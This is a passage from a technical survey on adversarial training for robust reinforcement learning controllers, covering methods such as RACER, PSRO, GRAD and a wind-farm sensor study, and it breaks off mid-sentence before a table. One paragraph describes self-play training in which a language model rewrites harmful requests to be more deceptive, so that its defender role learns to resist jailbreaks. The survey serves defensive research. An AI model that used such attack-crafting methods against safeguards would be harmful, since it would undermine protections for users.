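The condition depends on the best return a controller could achieve, which may be far higher than the current controller's return. In the report game, the best return is 1 if the reports are honest and 1/2 against the strongest adversary, so α = 0.6 requires that a controller be able to earn at least 0.8. An adversary that always lies meets this condition, because a controller can earn 1 by doing the opposite of every report, but an adversary that lies half the time does not. The condition therefore limits how much information the adversary can destroy, not how often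 it can lie.

Whether the controller learns to avoid danger depends on the perturbation set. Suppose crossing the bridge earns 10, a detour earns 8, and the adversary uses its full allowance with α = 0.6. If the strongest attack could reduce both returns to 0, the adversary must leave 6 on the bridge and 4.8 on the detour, so the bridge is still better. Schott and colleagues prove that when the strongest attack can destroy all reward, the best policy without an attack stays optimal. If the strongest attack could instead reduce the bridge's return to 0 but the detour's only to 7, the detour would return 7.6 and the bridge 6, so the controller would learn to take the detour.

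For a real robot, nobody knows the best achievable returns, so the method trains a network to predict the return of a slowly updated copy of the controller under attacks of different sizes. It computes the direction of each attack from the gradients of the controller and its critic, and finds the largest size that meets the condition. It then draws the actual size from a distribution in which some values exceed this limit.

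Schott and colleagues tested the method on falsified readings for HalfCheetah, with three seeds. An α of 0.6 gave the best results. Controllers trained with a constant attack size did well only near that size. Training on random sizes made them robust over a wider range, but reward-preserving training gave higher returns at every attack size tested and without an attack. The attacks in these tests were calculated from gradients, and an adversary that learns to plan ahead might do more damage.

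### RACER

Wu and colleagues' method, RACER, builds on QARL and changes the adversary's reward to

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the controller's reward and R(s) measures how close the system is to failure. R(s) is a weighted sum of the amounts by which the state crosses certain thresholds. For the walker, the thresholds are a torso height below 1.2, an uprightness below 1 and a speed above 2. A torso height of 0.7, for example, adds 0.5 times its weight. The adversary pays this penalty at every step, so it gains less from knocking the walker down and keeping it there.

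On the running walker, this reward led to higher and steadier returns than a version without R(s), while a version that strengthened attacks near failure destabilised training. Both players see the true state in these experiments. A sensor adversary could receive the same reward, but R(s) measures physical danger, not how ambiguous the sensor readings are, so it would not stop the adversary from making the readings useless while the robot stands upright.

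RACER also changes how the critics learn. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. Wu and colleagues argue that attacks make the critics disagree more, so the lower estimate becomes too pessimistic. They add a penalty of

λ(q₀ − q₁)² / (4S),

where q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates and S is their average size. They report that both changes help, but their chosen weight, λ = 0.0001, makes the penalty tiny. If the estimates are 10 and 6 and the correct value is 8, the ordinary squared error is 8 and the penalty is 0.00005. Results for different values of λ also rose and fell without a clear pattern, so the penalty may have had little effect.

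For the final test, Wu and colleagues froze each controller and trained a new adversary against it. The table gives the average return over five seeds, plus or minus one standard deviation:

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (not attacked) | 261 ± 56 | 119 ± 160 | 275 ± 62 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
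| Langevin dynamics | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but the ranges overlap widely. On Walker-Run it leads RARL by 42, with a standard error of about 31. On Hopper-Stand it leads by 37, although its runs have a standard deviation of 191. On Cheetah-Run it leads QARL by 17. On Cartpole-Balance, RARL, QARL and RACER all score within a point of the unattacked SAC controller, but the adversary's maximum force there was only 0.005, compared with 1.0 on the other tasks.

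Wu and colleagues did not attack the SAC controllers, so the table can't show how much adversarial training helped. On Walker-Run and Cheetah-Run, RARL's controllers scored almost as high under attack as SAC's did without an attack. Either RARL's controllers resisted the attack well, or the new adversary was too weak to do much damage. Attacking the SAC controllers in the same way would have helped distinguish these explanations.

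### The cost of changing the adversary's reward

The adversaries used by Ma, Huang, Wu and their colleagues no longer receive the exact negative of the controller's reward, so these games are not zero-sum and the adversary need not choose the most harmful attack. Suppose one push would knock RACER's walker down, giving r = 0 and R(s) = 0.5, and another would only slow it, giving r = 0.4 and R(s) = 0. The adversary would score −0.5 for the first push and −0.4 for the second, so it would choose the second. The controller might then never experience the more harmful push in training, and its return against this adversary is a poor measure of its worst-case performance.

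The game can also lose its equilibrium. In the report game with Huang and colleagues' α = 1/2, an adversary that tells the truth half the time causes no regret, because no controller could do better against it. The adversary therefore does best by always lying or always telling the truth, and the controller then does best by switching to the opposite response. No pair of policies is stable, so two learners that only react to each other will keep cycling through the same policies.

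Curricula avoid this drawback if they end with the adversary at full strength and with the original reward. Reward-preserving attacks also leave the adversary's objective unchanged, but a worst-case result covers only the attacks that meet the reward-preserving condition.

Defenders of the changed rewards can reply that they want a better controller, not an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues point out that zero-sum training of neural networks may have no equilibrium. Zero-sum training can also leave a controller unable to do its task, like the car on the ramp. A designer who would not have reached the equilibrium loses little by changing the adversary's reward during training. Measuring the worst case afterwards, however, requires a test adversary that receives the exact negative of the controller's reward and can use its full range of attacks. If the adversary is still restrained as it was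 in training, the controller will look safer than it is.

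## The latest opponent, a pool of opponents, or both learning at once

A controller's robustness depends partly on which opponents it trains against. These can be only the newest adversary, a pool of old and new ones, or an adversary that is learning at the same time. RARL keeps only the newest version of each player, which saves storage, but the controller can lose abilities it had earlier.

### How a controller forgets

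A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights. Training on new episodes changes these weights, and nothing in the update protects behaviour that the new episodes don't require. Researchers call the resulting loss of skills *catastrophic forgetting*. A controller that trains only against the newest adversary can lose its defence against older ones and get worse at its task when its sensor readings are uncorrupted.

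Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the best response to one opponent may be a bad response to another. In the report game, the best response to an adversary that always lies earns 0 with an honest sensor. In other cases, one network could handle both opponents but gets worse against one of them because it no longer trains against it. A car controller with memory might detect from successive readings whether someone is tampering with its position sensor, and drive well either way. But if the newest adversary tampers in every episode, training never rewards driving well with honest readings.

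An agent that forgets how to use accurate sensor readings is also vulnerable to adversaries. The perturbation set B(s) normally includes the true state, so an adversary can exploit the agent by leaving its readings unchanged.

### Averaging over past opponents

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, keeps old opponents relevant. In every round, each player finds its best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In the report game, let the controller start by trusting reports and the adversary by telling the truth. If two replies are equally good, a player keeps its previous one. The share of rounds in which the controller trusts the report then swings around one half, and is furthest from it at these points:

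| Rounds played | Rounds in which the controller trusted the report | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 13 | 3 | 23% |
| 31 | 21 | 68% |
| 57 | 21 | 37% |

The average approaches the equilibrium, but halving the distance takes roughly four times as many rounds. In any single round, the controller still either trusts every report or distrusts every report, so its latest policy is no less exploitable than before. Neural fictitious self-play therefore trains an additional network to imitate the average of a player's past best responses, and uses that network as the final policy.

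Averaging helps only if the controller still has useful choices. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) let an adversary remove some of a poker player's options. A Q-learning player's average result fell from +0.05 to −3.50 per hand. A player using fictitious play lost less than half as much, falling from −0.01 to −1.58. Kujur concludes that averaging cannot restore options the adversary has removed.

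### Adding best responses to a table

In 2003, Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced the *double oracle* method, which calculates how much weight each past opponent deserves instead of weighting them equally. It goes as follows:

1. Each player starts with a small set of policies.
2. The program fills in a table with the result of every pairing and calculates the equilibrium of this smaller game, in which players may choose only from their sets.
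3. Each player finds its best response, among all possible policies, to the opponent's equilibrium mix and adds it to its set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither player can gain from a new policy.

In the report game, suppose the controller starts with only "trust" and the adversary with only "tell the truth". The adversary adds "lie". In the enlarged table the adversary always lies, so the controller adds "distrust". The table now contains the whole game, and at equilibrium each player mixes its two policies evenly. The method stops after adding two policies, whereas fictitious play is still 13 percentage points from the equilibrium after 57 rounds.

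However, the report game has only two deterministic policies per player. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that in the worst case the method must list every policy, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Listing all 2^2,046 plans of the controller with memory would be impossible.

Lanctot and colleagues adapt the method to neural networks as *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response instead of computing it exactly. The new policy trains against one of the opponent's frozen policies, drawn at the start of each episode according to the current mix. After training, the program estimates the missing entries of the table by simulating episodes between the new policy and all existing opponents.

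Changing the weights on the opponent's policies turns PSRO into other methods, including all three training schedules:

| Opponents that the learner meets | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the newest finished policy | Latest-opponent training |
| Only the policy that is still learning | Simultaneous training |
| All finished policies, equally often | Fictitious play |
| Finished policies in equilibrium proportions | Double oracle |

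Equilibrium weights don't fully prevent forgetting. If the controller always does worse under tampering than with honest readings, the honest sensor gets no weight and the controller stops practising with it. If the controller's return with honest readings then fell below the value of the game, the adversary's best response would be to send honest readings, and they would get weight again. The method therefore protects the nominal return only down to the worst-case value. Lanctot and colleagues give every policy a minimum share so that the policies they train also work in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. A designer who cares about nominal performance could likewise reserve some episodes for honest sensors.

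### How much a pool helps

Lanctot and colleagues measured how far players overfit to their training partners by repeating the same training with different random seeds and swapping partners between runs. In one game, two players move through a maze, see only the area around them, and score by tagging each other with a beam of light. The table shows the share of the total score that pairs lost after the swap. The PSRO variant trains ten levels of policies in parallel, and its final player is a mix of them.

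| Map | Simultaneous training | PSRO variant, full mix | PSRO variant, newest policy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34% | 6% | 15% |
| Small 3 | 63% | 8% | 27% |
| Small 4 | 72% | 15% | 12% |

The loss under simultaneous training was greater on larger maps, where the players saw less of their surroundings, so hidden information may make overfitting worse. But the score adds up both players' rewards and the game isn't zero-sum, so these percentages don't measure exploitability. On two of the three maps, the full mix did better than the newest policy alone, which suggests a designer should keep the old networks after training.

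Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play in a small poker game, where they could calculate how far each player was from equilibrium. PSRO improved faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended closer to equilibrium. PSRO still did better against fixed opponents, so better results against them did not mean lower exploitability.

PSRO also takes a lot of computation and data. With ten policies per player, the table has 100 pairings to simulate, and one more policy for each player adds 21. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the part that takes the most computation. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that training the best responses takes a lot of data and may still produce poor ones. A poor best response can also make training look finished when it isn't.

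### Several adversaries that keep learning

The opponents in a pool can keep learning instead of being frozen. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues train one controller against several adversaries, all of which are still learning.

In one example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary acts as a wind from the north or south. A deterministic adversary always pushes the same way in the same state, so the robot learns to lean against it and may fall over when the wind stops. An adversary that picks a new direction at random at every step doesn't help much, because its pushes roughly cancel out. The robot needs to prepare for a wind that could come from either side and then persist. A single memoryless adversary can't produce such a wind because it can't coordinate its random choices over time, but two adversaries can, one for each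 direction.

The method initialises several adversary networks with different random weights and picks one at random at the start of each episode. After a batch of episodes, PPO updates the controller using all the episodes and each adversary using only its own. The reward doesn't force the adversaries to differ, but Vinitsky and colleagues expect them to, because a controller that specialises against one adversary gives the others something to exploit.

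The adversaries disturb the controller's action by up to a quarter of its maximum. Both players see the same state. When Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between training runs, controllers trained against a single adversary did badly against those from other runs, despite high returns against their own. Controllers trained against three adversaries still did well after the swap. This could have been because the three adversaries were weaker, so the researchers also tested the controllers on robots with unfamiliar friction.

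The table gives the average return over eight such tests and ten training runs. For comparison, it includes *domain randomisation*, which trains without an adversary on robots with randomly drawn mass and friction.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5592 | 2908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5664 | 3206 |
| Three adversaries | 1598 | 6046 | 3272 |
| Five adversaries | 1565 | 6406 | 3203 |
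| Domain randomisation | 1636 | 3656 | 3613 |

Training with three adversaries worked much better than training with one on Hopper, but only 7% better on HalfCheetah and 2% better on Ant. In separate Hopper tests with changed mass and friction, training with one adversary gave a return of 1,094, below the 1,182 from training with none. Training with three gave 2,039.

Domain randomisation was best on two robots, but on HalfCheetah it did worse than ordinary training. The controller had learned to sacrifice performance in all other conditions to do well at low friction. With a different range of friction values, domain randomisation became the most robust method on HalfCheetah too. The adversaries needed no such range, which is an advantage when the designer doesn't know which properties will vary.

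On Hopper, returns rose as the pool grew to three adversaries, then roughly declined up to the largest pool, which had eleven. Total training stayed the same, so each adversary in a larger pool learned from fewer episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues have no firm explanation of why a pool helps. It may approximate the random mix of adversaries that an equilibrium requires, or just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. They also ask whether a single adversary would do as well if it received a random number as an extra input, which would let it choose north or south once and stick to its choice.

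A controller that can't see which opponent it faces may also have to infer this during the episode. Shen and How (2019), in *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games*, study games in which only the opponent knows its own type, as when a police officer looks for an attacker in a crowd. They combine a pool of trained opponents into one model of how each type behaves, which the protagonist uses to update its belief about the opponent's type with Bayes' rule. This worked better than a recurrent network that had to learn from the raw history, but the belief is wrong if the real opponent behaves unlike the pool. Shen and How also select which opponents to keep automatically, by training a separate opponent to probe the protagonist's weaknesses. With the same computation, this made the protagonist much more robust than training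 on an unselected pool. The hidden type is simpler than a sensor adversary's information because it stays the same for the whole episode.

### Errors that persist

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, apply PSRO to falsified sensors. They object that the usual limits allow an adversary to shift a reading fully one way at one moment and fully the other way at the next, whereas real disturbances such as wind tend to persist. Their adversary has to obey two limits on its error pₜ at time t:

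|pₜ| ≤ ε and |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ| ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so the error takes at least ten steps to go from one extreme to the other. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the second limit has no effect, so the adversary is the usual one.

In their experiments, adversaries under the second limit often did more damage to existing robust controllers than the usual adversary did, even though the limit only removes options. Every error sequence they used was also available to the usual adversary, so the usual adversary can't have found its best attack. Liang and colleagues suggest that the limit makes the search easier by ruling out many bad attacks. It also rules out some errors that reveal an adversary, such as the sudden jump that let the car narrow down its position.

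GRAD treats training as a zero-sum game in which the controller sees only part of the state. Both players use an LSTM for memory. In each round, a new controller trains against the current mix of adversaries, using only falsified readings. A new adversary then trains against the mix of controllers, using the true states. GRAD adds both to their sets, fills in the payoff table and calculates a new mix for each side, and it returns the final mix of controllers.

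Liang and colleagues prove that this process reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, there are finitely many actions and every best response is nearly optimal. Each round that falls short of equilibrium must add a new deterministic policy to the sets, and only finitely many such policies exist. The proof doesn't cover their experiments, in which robots have continuous actions, and the number of policies is so large that the argument gives no useful bound on training time.

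For the tests, they trained ten controllers per configuration, took the median one and trained new adversaries against it from scratch. Under persistent sensor errors, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. In a variant of this test, each new error had to stay close to the mean of the previous ten. The returns were as follows:

| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better of the two |
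|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2334 | 2256 | 2869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2137 | 2619 | 3134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3669 | 4228 | 4439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2689 | 3229 | 3617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1573 | 2017 | 2736 | 36% |

GRAD also did well against the usual adversary and without any attack, but the pool may not account for all of its lead. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the easier tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, compared with 2 million and 10 million for the ATLA methods. It also raised the error limits gradually over the first half of training. Isolating the pool's effect would require training a controller against only the latest opponent, with the same number of steps and the same gradual increase in error limits. Training GRAD took about 20 hours on one graphics processor for the easier tasks and 40 for the harder ones.

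### Three schedules on a wind farm

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares all three schedules in a game where the adversary sees the true sensor values and the controller sees only falsified ones. The game simulates two wind turbines, one behind the other. The upstream turbine leaves a wake of slower air that reduces the downstream turbine's power. Turning the upstream turbine slightly out of the wind lowers its own power but pushes the wake aside, so the pair can produce more in total. The controller adjusts the turbines' angles, and its reward is the percentage by which their power exceeds that of turbines that always face the wind.

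Each turbine reports four measurements, which the adversary can falsify within these limits:

| Measurement | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Wind speed | 4 m/s |
| Wind direction | 10° |
| Turbine's angle to the wind | 20° |
| Power | 0.5 MW |

The errors start at zero and can change by at most a tenth of their limit per step, so they persist as in GRAD. Each step lasts 10 seconds. The controller has no recurrent memory, but it receives the current readings and the ten before them, which cover 100 seconds. Both players use PPO and train for 250,000 steps per round.

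The three schedules have names in the study that differ from the usual ones:

| Name in the study | Schedule | Whom the controller trains against |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Race | Latest opponent | The adversary from the previous round |
| Synthetic Self Play | Pool | All earlier adversaries and random sensor noise, equally often |
| Self-Play | Simultaneous | An adversary that is learning at the same time |

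Quick and colleagues also trained a controller on random noise alone. This noise combined small independent errors with a bias that was constant within each episode and drawn from the same range the adversary could use.

Training against the latest opponent caused clear forgetting. Its controllers generally got worse with honest sensors over the rounds, with a low point in round 4 and a recovery after round 6. The round 6 controller could no longer handle random noise, and the round 9 controller could no longer work with honest sensors. Training against the pool gave the best results with honest sensors and with random noise in nearly every round, but after round 8 its controllers also lost the ability to work with honest sensors. The pool contained random noise but no honest sensor, and each member's share shrank as the pool grew. Under simultaneous training, performance with honest sensors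 dipped early and then slowly recovered.

Adversaries trained with the latest-opponent and pool schedules also forgot some of what they had learned. Quick and colleagues tested them against a planning program that calculates the best angles from the measured wind, and later adversaries reduced its performance less than the first ones had.

Under simultaneous training, the results levelled off with the adversary dominating the controller. The other two schedules showed no sign of settling, and Quick and colleagues think it likely that none of the three will ever converge.

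They finally compared the strongest controller and the strongest adversary from each schedule. In its worst case, the best latest-opponent controller still produced 7.9% more power than the baseline. The other controllers had worst-case losses of 32% and, for the one trained on random noise, 39%. One adversary made the downstream turbine's power appear to be zero, and the noise-trained controller responded by turning the turbines so far that real ones would probably have broken. Against the same adversary, the best latest-opponent controller, from round 7, produced about 16% more power than the baseline.

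### How far to trust the ranking

These results are stronger evidence for training against an adversary instead of random noise than for choosing one schedule over another. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between training runs and would almost certainly change with other random seeds. They average results over five wind conditions, which shows how a finished controller copes with different winds but not how reliably a schedule produces a good controller.

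The schedules also differed in how they collected data, not only in the choice of opponent. The latest-opponent and pool schedules ran six simulations in parallel and took 512 steps from each per update, while simultaneous training took 2,048 steps per update from a single simulation. Wind conditions change only between episodes, so a single simulation provides fewer of them per update, which may have contributed to the poor result of simultaneous training. The adversary's better information could be another reason, since under simultaneous training the controller never has a whole round to learn to counter a frozen adversary.

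The winning controller's score is also likely to owe something to luck. Quick and colleagues chose each schedule's controller from many saved ones by its average result against that schedule's own adversaries, and one of the opponents in the final comparison came from those same adversaries. If ten equally good controllers had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best would on average appear almost 8 points better than it was. The adversaries from the other two schedules are a fairer test because they played no part in choosing the latest-opponent controller. But none of the adversaries had trained against the final controller, so its true worst case may be lower than 7.9%.

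Selecting the controller from round 7 involved testing every saved controller against all the old opponents, which training had discarded. A designer who kept the controller from round 9 instead would have had one that no longer worked with unmanipulated sensors. This result supports saving every version of the controller and testing it against a pool of opponents, even if training uses only the latest opponent.

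Quick and colleagues make conflicting statements about which adversary was strongest. When they compare the schedules round by round, they call the adversaries from simultaneous training by far the most potent. In the final comparison, they say the latest-opponent schedule produced the most formidable one. One measure averages over many controllers, while the other covers only the selected few. An adversary can look strong because the controllers it faces are weak, so neither statement shows how much damage each adversary could do to a good controller.

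The task may also reward ignoring the sensors. The true wind direction varies only between 267° and 273°, so an adversary that always reports 270° hides it while using at most 3° of its 10° allowance. It can hide the wind speed, which varies between 6 and 7 m/s, just as easily. A program that always turned the upstream turbine by the same angle would be unaffected by false readings, so comparing the trained controller with it would show how much the controller gains from its sensors. A longer memory might also help. The adversary's errors start at zero, so the first readings of an episode are accurate, but the controller loses them after 100 seconds.

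Simultaneous training has done better in a very different setting. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a language model to resist prompts designed to make it give harmful answers. One network plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it more deceptive, and as the defender, it answers the result. Rewards from a separate judge model penalise the defender for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything. On one benchmark, disguised harmful requests succeeded 74% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model, 51% after the defender had trained alone on fixed attacks, and 37% after joint training. On another benchmark, of well-known attack prompts, 10% to 11% of attacks succeeded after either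 kind of training. The jointly trained model answered 97% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 99% for the original. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt in a way the judge rates as safe, provided that a plain refusal scores zero, but they don't prove that training reaches an equilibrium.

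## Do co-trained controllers withstand new adversaries and beat cheaper defences?

When the return in a training log stops changing, the two learners may have reached an equilibrium, may be improving at the same rate, or may be cycling through strategies. The log isn't enough to tell which, because it records each controller's return only against the adversary from the same round.

A *cross-play matrix* can help. It lists the result of every saved controller against every saved adversary. Suppose training saves both players after each of three rounds, and the logged return is 50 every time. The controllers might then earn these returns against the adversaries from rounds 1, 2 and 3:

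| Controller | Equilibrium | Both improving | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 30, 10 | 50, 20, 80 |
| Round 2 | 50, 50, 50 | 70, 50, 30 | 80, 50, 20 |
| Round 3 | 50, 50, 50 | 90, 70, 50 | 20, 80, 50 |

If both players are improving, the newest controller does best against every old adversary, but if they are cycling through strategies, it loses to the adversary from round 1. Quick and colleagues used tests like this to find the forgetting in their wind-farm controllers. But no saved adversary has trained against the final controller, so it may have a weakness that none of them found, even if every entry in the matrix is 50.

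### Attacking a frozen controller

The stronger test is to train a new, unrestrained adversary against the frozen controller until the adversary stops improving. The controller's return against this adversary is only an upper bound on its worst-case return. If the new adversary reduces the return to 3,000, a better one might reduce it to 200. PA-AD exposed a weakness of about this size in the ATLA controller for Ant.

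How tight the bound is depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained PA-AD adversaries with 432 combinations of settings against controllers from six defences. The most damaging 5% of settings overlapped little between controllers, so settings that break one defence may barely affect another. A tester who tunes the attack on one defence and reuses it on the others will overestimate how robust the others are.

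They therefore used 2,328 attackers per controller, where earlier work had used between 30 and 216. Of these, 1,296 were PA-AD adversaries, 600 were ATLA's type of adversary, and 432 used Robust SARSA, which estimates the value of each action and looks for readings that lead to low-value ones. A companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), put the computation at 1,382 processor-hours for one method on one task. Trying a few settings at random takes less computation. In a test with Robust SARSA, trying more random settings, up to 56, came closer to the strongest attack but never beat the full search.

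Averaging over attackers can also be misleading, because a controller that copes with most attackers but collapses against a few may have the best average. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest return, or the conditional value at risk, which here is the average over the most damaging attackers. However, for each attacker, they themselves report the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarter of episodes. If the robot falls in a fifth of its episodes, those falls are left out of the result.

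A test should also use several training seeds, because one good controller may be luck. It should report nominal return alongside worst-case return, because a robot that ignores its sensors and stands still loses no return under attack, even if its nominal return is low.

### New opponents in humanoid games and Go

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) also tested agents against new opponents, in simulated humanoid games. It froze players that had learned through self-play, then trained opponents against them. These opponents often won by moving in ways that confused the player, not by playing well. Players resisted the attacks much better when they couldn't see the opponent. Retraining a player against one such opponent protected it from that opponent, but not from a new one trained against the retrained player. Belaire and colleagues cite this work when they argue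 that adversarial training often fails against unfamiliar adversaries.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats the Go program KataGo with a "cyclic" attack, which exploits KataGo's misjudgement of stones that form a ring. KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which this attack was under way, and KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary. After further training against the defended KataGo, the adversary beat it again, but each gain in win rate took more computation than against an undefended network. The researchers thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make an attack require too much computation to be practical.

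*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested later versions of KataGo. The share of training games that began from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent, and the strongest network from the end of 2023 had received over twice as much of this training as one from May 2023. A new adversary still won 91% of games against the stronger network when KataGo used 512 search steps per move. The adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones repeatedly instead of using the cyclic attack. It won less often when KataGo searched much longer. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

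These results apply only partly to sensor attacks. Both Go players see the whole board, so the adversary wins without better information. KataGo's defence also relied mostly on chosen starting positions rather than training against an adversary that kept learning. But a Go opponent can steer the game into a huge number of unfamiliar positions, while a sensor adversary must keep each reading within B(s). The humanoid games are somewhat closer to sensor attacks because the opponent does harm partly by changing what the other player observes. The Go results do show that resistance to an old attack is weak evidence of resistance to the next one, and the ATLA controller for Ant failed in the same way.

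### Defences without a second learner

If co-training doesn't guarantee resistance to new adversaries, it has to outperform simpler methods to justify the extra training. Several of these methods use the same perturbation set but don't run separate episodes to train an adversary.

**SA-PPO**, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with the SA-MDP, is PPO with the smoothness penalty that they later combined with ATLA. For each state, it finds the reading in B(s) that changes the controller's action probabilities most, and penalises the size of that change. For example, suppose a controller draws its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2 and a mean of 4 times the reading. Shifting the reading by 0.05 moves the mean by 0.2, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the change, is 0.2²/(2 × 0.2²) = 0.5. If the mean instead equals the reading, the same shift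 gives a divergence of about 0.03.

The companion paper by Andam and colleagues corrects the theorem behind this penalty. The gap between nominal and worst-case return is at most

2R/(1−γ)² × D,

where R is the largest reward per step and D is the average change in the action probabilities (the total variation distance, which lies between 0 and 1). With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 20,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.005. It explains why smoothness helps, but in practice it guarantees little.

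The penalty also treats harmless and disastrous changes of action alike, and it doesn't teach the controller to plan a safer route. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking a wider bridge in fog.

**RADIAL** (Oikarinen et al., 2021) calculates limits on the network's output for all readings in B(s). If a unit computes 3a − 2b, and the inputs a = 1 and b = 2 may each shift by up to 0.1, its output must lie between −1.5 and −0.5. Repeating this through the layers gives limits on the probability of each action. RADIAL then trains on a worst-case version of the controller, in which actions that turned out better than average have the lowest probability within these limits and worse ones have the highest. It treats each step separately, so it doesn't account for how errors build up.

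**WocaR** (Liang and colleagues, 2022) adds the missing foresight. It uses similar limits to find which actions an adversary could provoke, and trains an additional network to estimate the worst-case return Q(s, a) from ordinary episodes. Its target is

r + γ × the lowest Q(s′, a′) among the actions a′ that the adversary could provoke in the next state.

In the earlier truck example, turning off the road is worth 2. The adversary can cause this turn at the next step, so driving on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 instead of 10. The controller then learns to favour actions with a high worst-case value.

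**Advis**, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, needs no additional network. It gives more weight to recorded episodes that would be more common under attack. If an attack would lower an action's probability from 0.6 to 0.4, that step multiplies the episode's weight by 2/3. After 20 such steps the weight is about 0.0003, so long episodes would have almost no influence on training. Advis therefore uses short stretches of each episode and gradually increases the size of the attack.

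**Virtual alternation** (VALT), by Nakanishi and colleagues, comes closest to co-training. In ordinary alternation, the adversary needs new episodes whenever the controller changes, which makes it hard to use algorithms such as SAC that learn from stored episodes. VALT avoids this because the adversary's value is the negative of the controller's. For a frozen controller, the value to the adversary of showing ŝ in true state s is

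−Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Q(s, a),

so the controller's own critic can also evaluate the adversary's choices. In the truck example, reporting "exit" scores −2 and reporting "road" scores −2.8, so the adversary reports "exit". One version of VALT searches for the worst reading with gradients and mixes it with random ones. The "soft" version trains a network to prefer harmful readings without always choosing the worst, similar to the adversary in QARL. Neither version collects episodes for the adversary.

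### Results on the same tasks and attacks

The newest comparison is by Andam and colleagues, from September 2026. All methods were trained for 2 million steps with the same small network. The table gives each method's nominal return, then its lowest return under any of the three kinds of attack. The training times are for HalfCheetah, where ordinary PPO took 1.2 hours.

| Method | Training time in hours | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
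|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2.2 | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 2.4 | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| WocaR | 2.5 | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| Advis | 1.7 | 4781 / 4111 | 2600 / 1569 | 4627 / 2155 |
| ATLA | 2.5 | 5401 / 343 | 3261 / 869 | 6132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.6 | 4294 / 1934 | 3106 / 615 | 5781 / 1624 |

ATLA had a lower worst-case return than the smoothness penalty on every task. PA-ATLA beat SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR on Walker2d, but lost to SA-PPO and RADIAL on the other two tasks and took about twice as long to train. Advis had the highest worst-case return on every task. However, it was the researchers' own method, and they chose each method's final settings using the same attackers they reported results for.

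The comparison also puts co-training at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues had trained ATLA for 5 million steps on these tasks, and their best version had an LSTM and the smoothness penalty. Andam and colleagues left out both so they could measure each method separately. In their companion paper, adding the penalty raised WocaR's worst-case return against the same set of attackers from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d. It raised RADIAL's from 543 to 3,977 on Walker2d. The gains on Hopper were much smaller. They also derive new upper bounds on the gap between nominal and worst-case return. These bounds contain the training objectives of RADIAL and WocaR plus the smoothness penalty, which helps explain why the combinations work. Andam and colleagues did not test ATLA with the penalty.

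Nakanishi and colleagues did, on all tasks except Walker2d, and used memory for the PPO methods where the published code offered it. The table gives the lowest average return across all their attacks, which included adversaries trained with both PPO and SAC:

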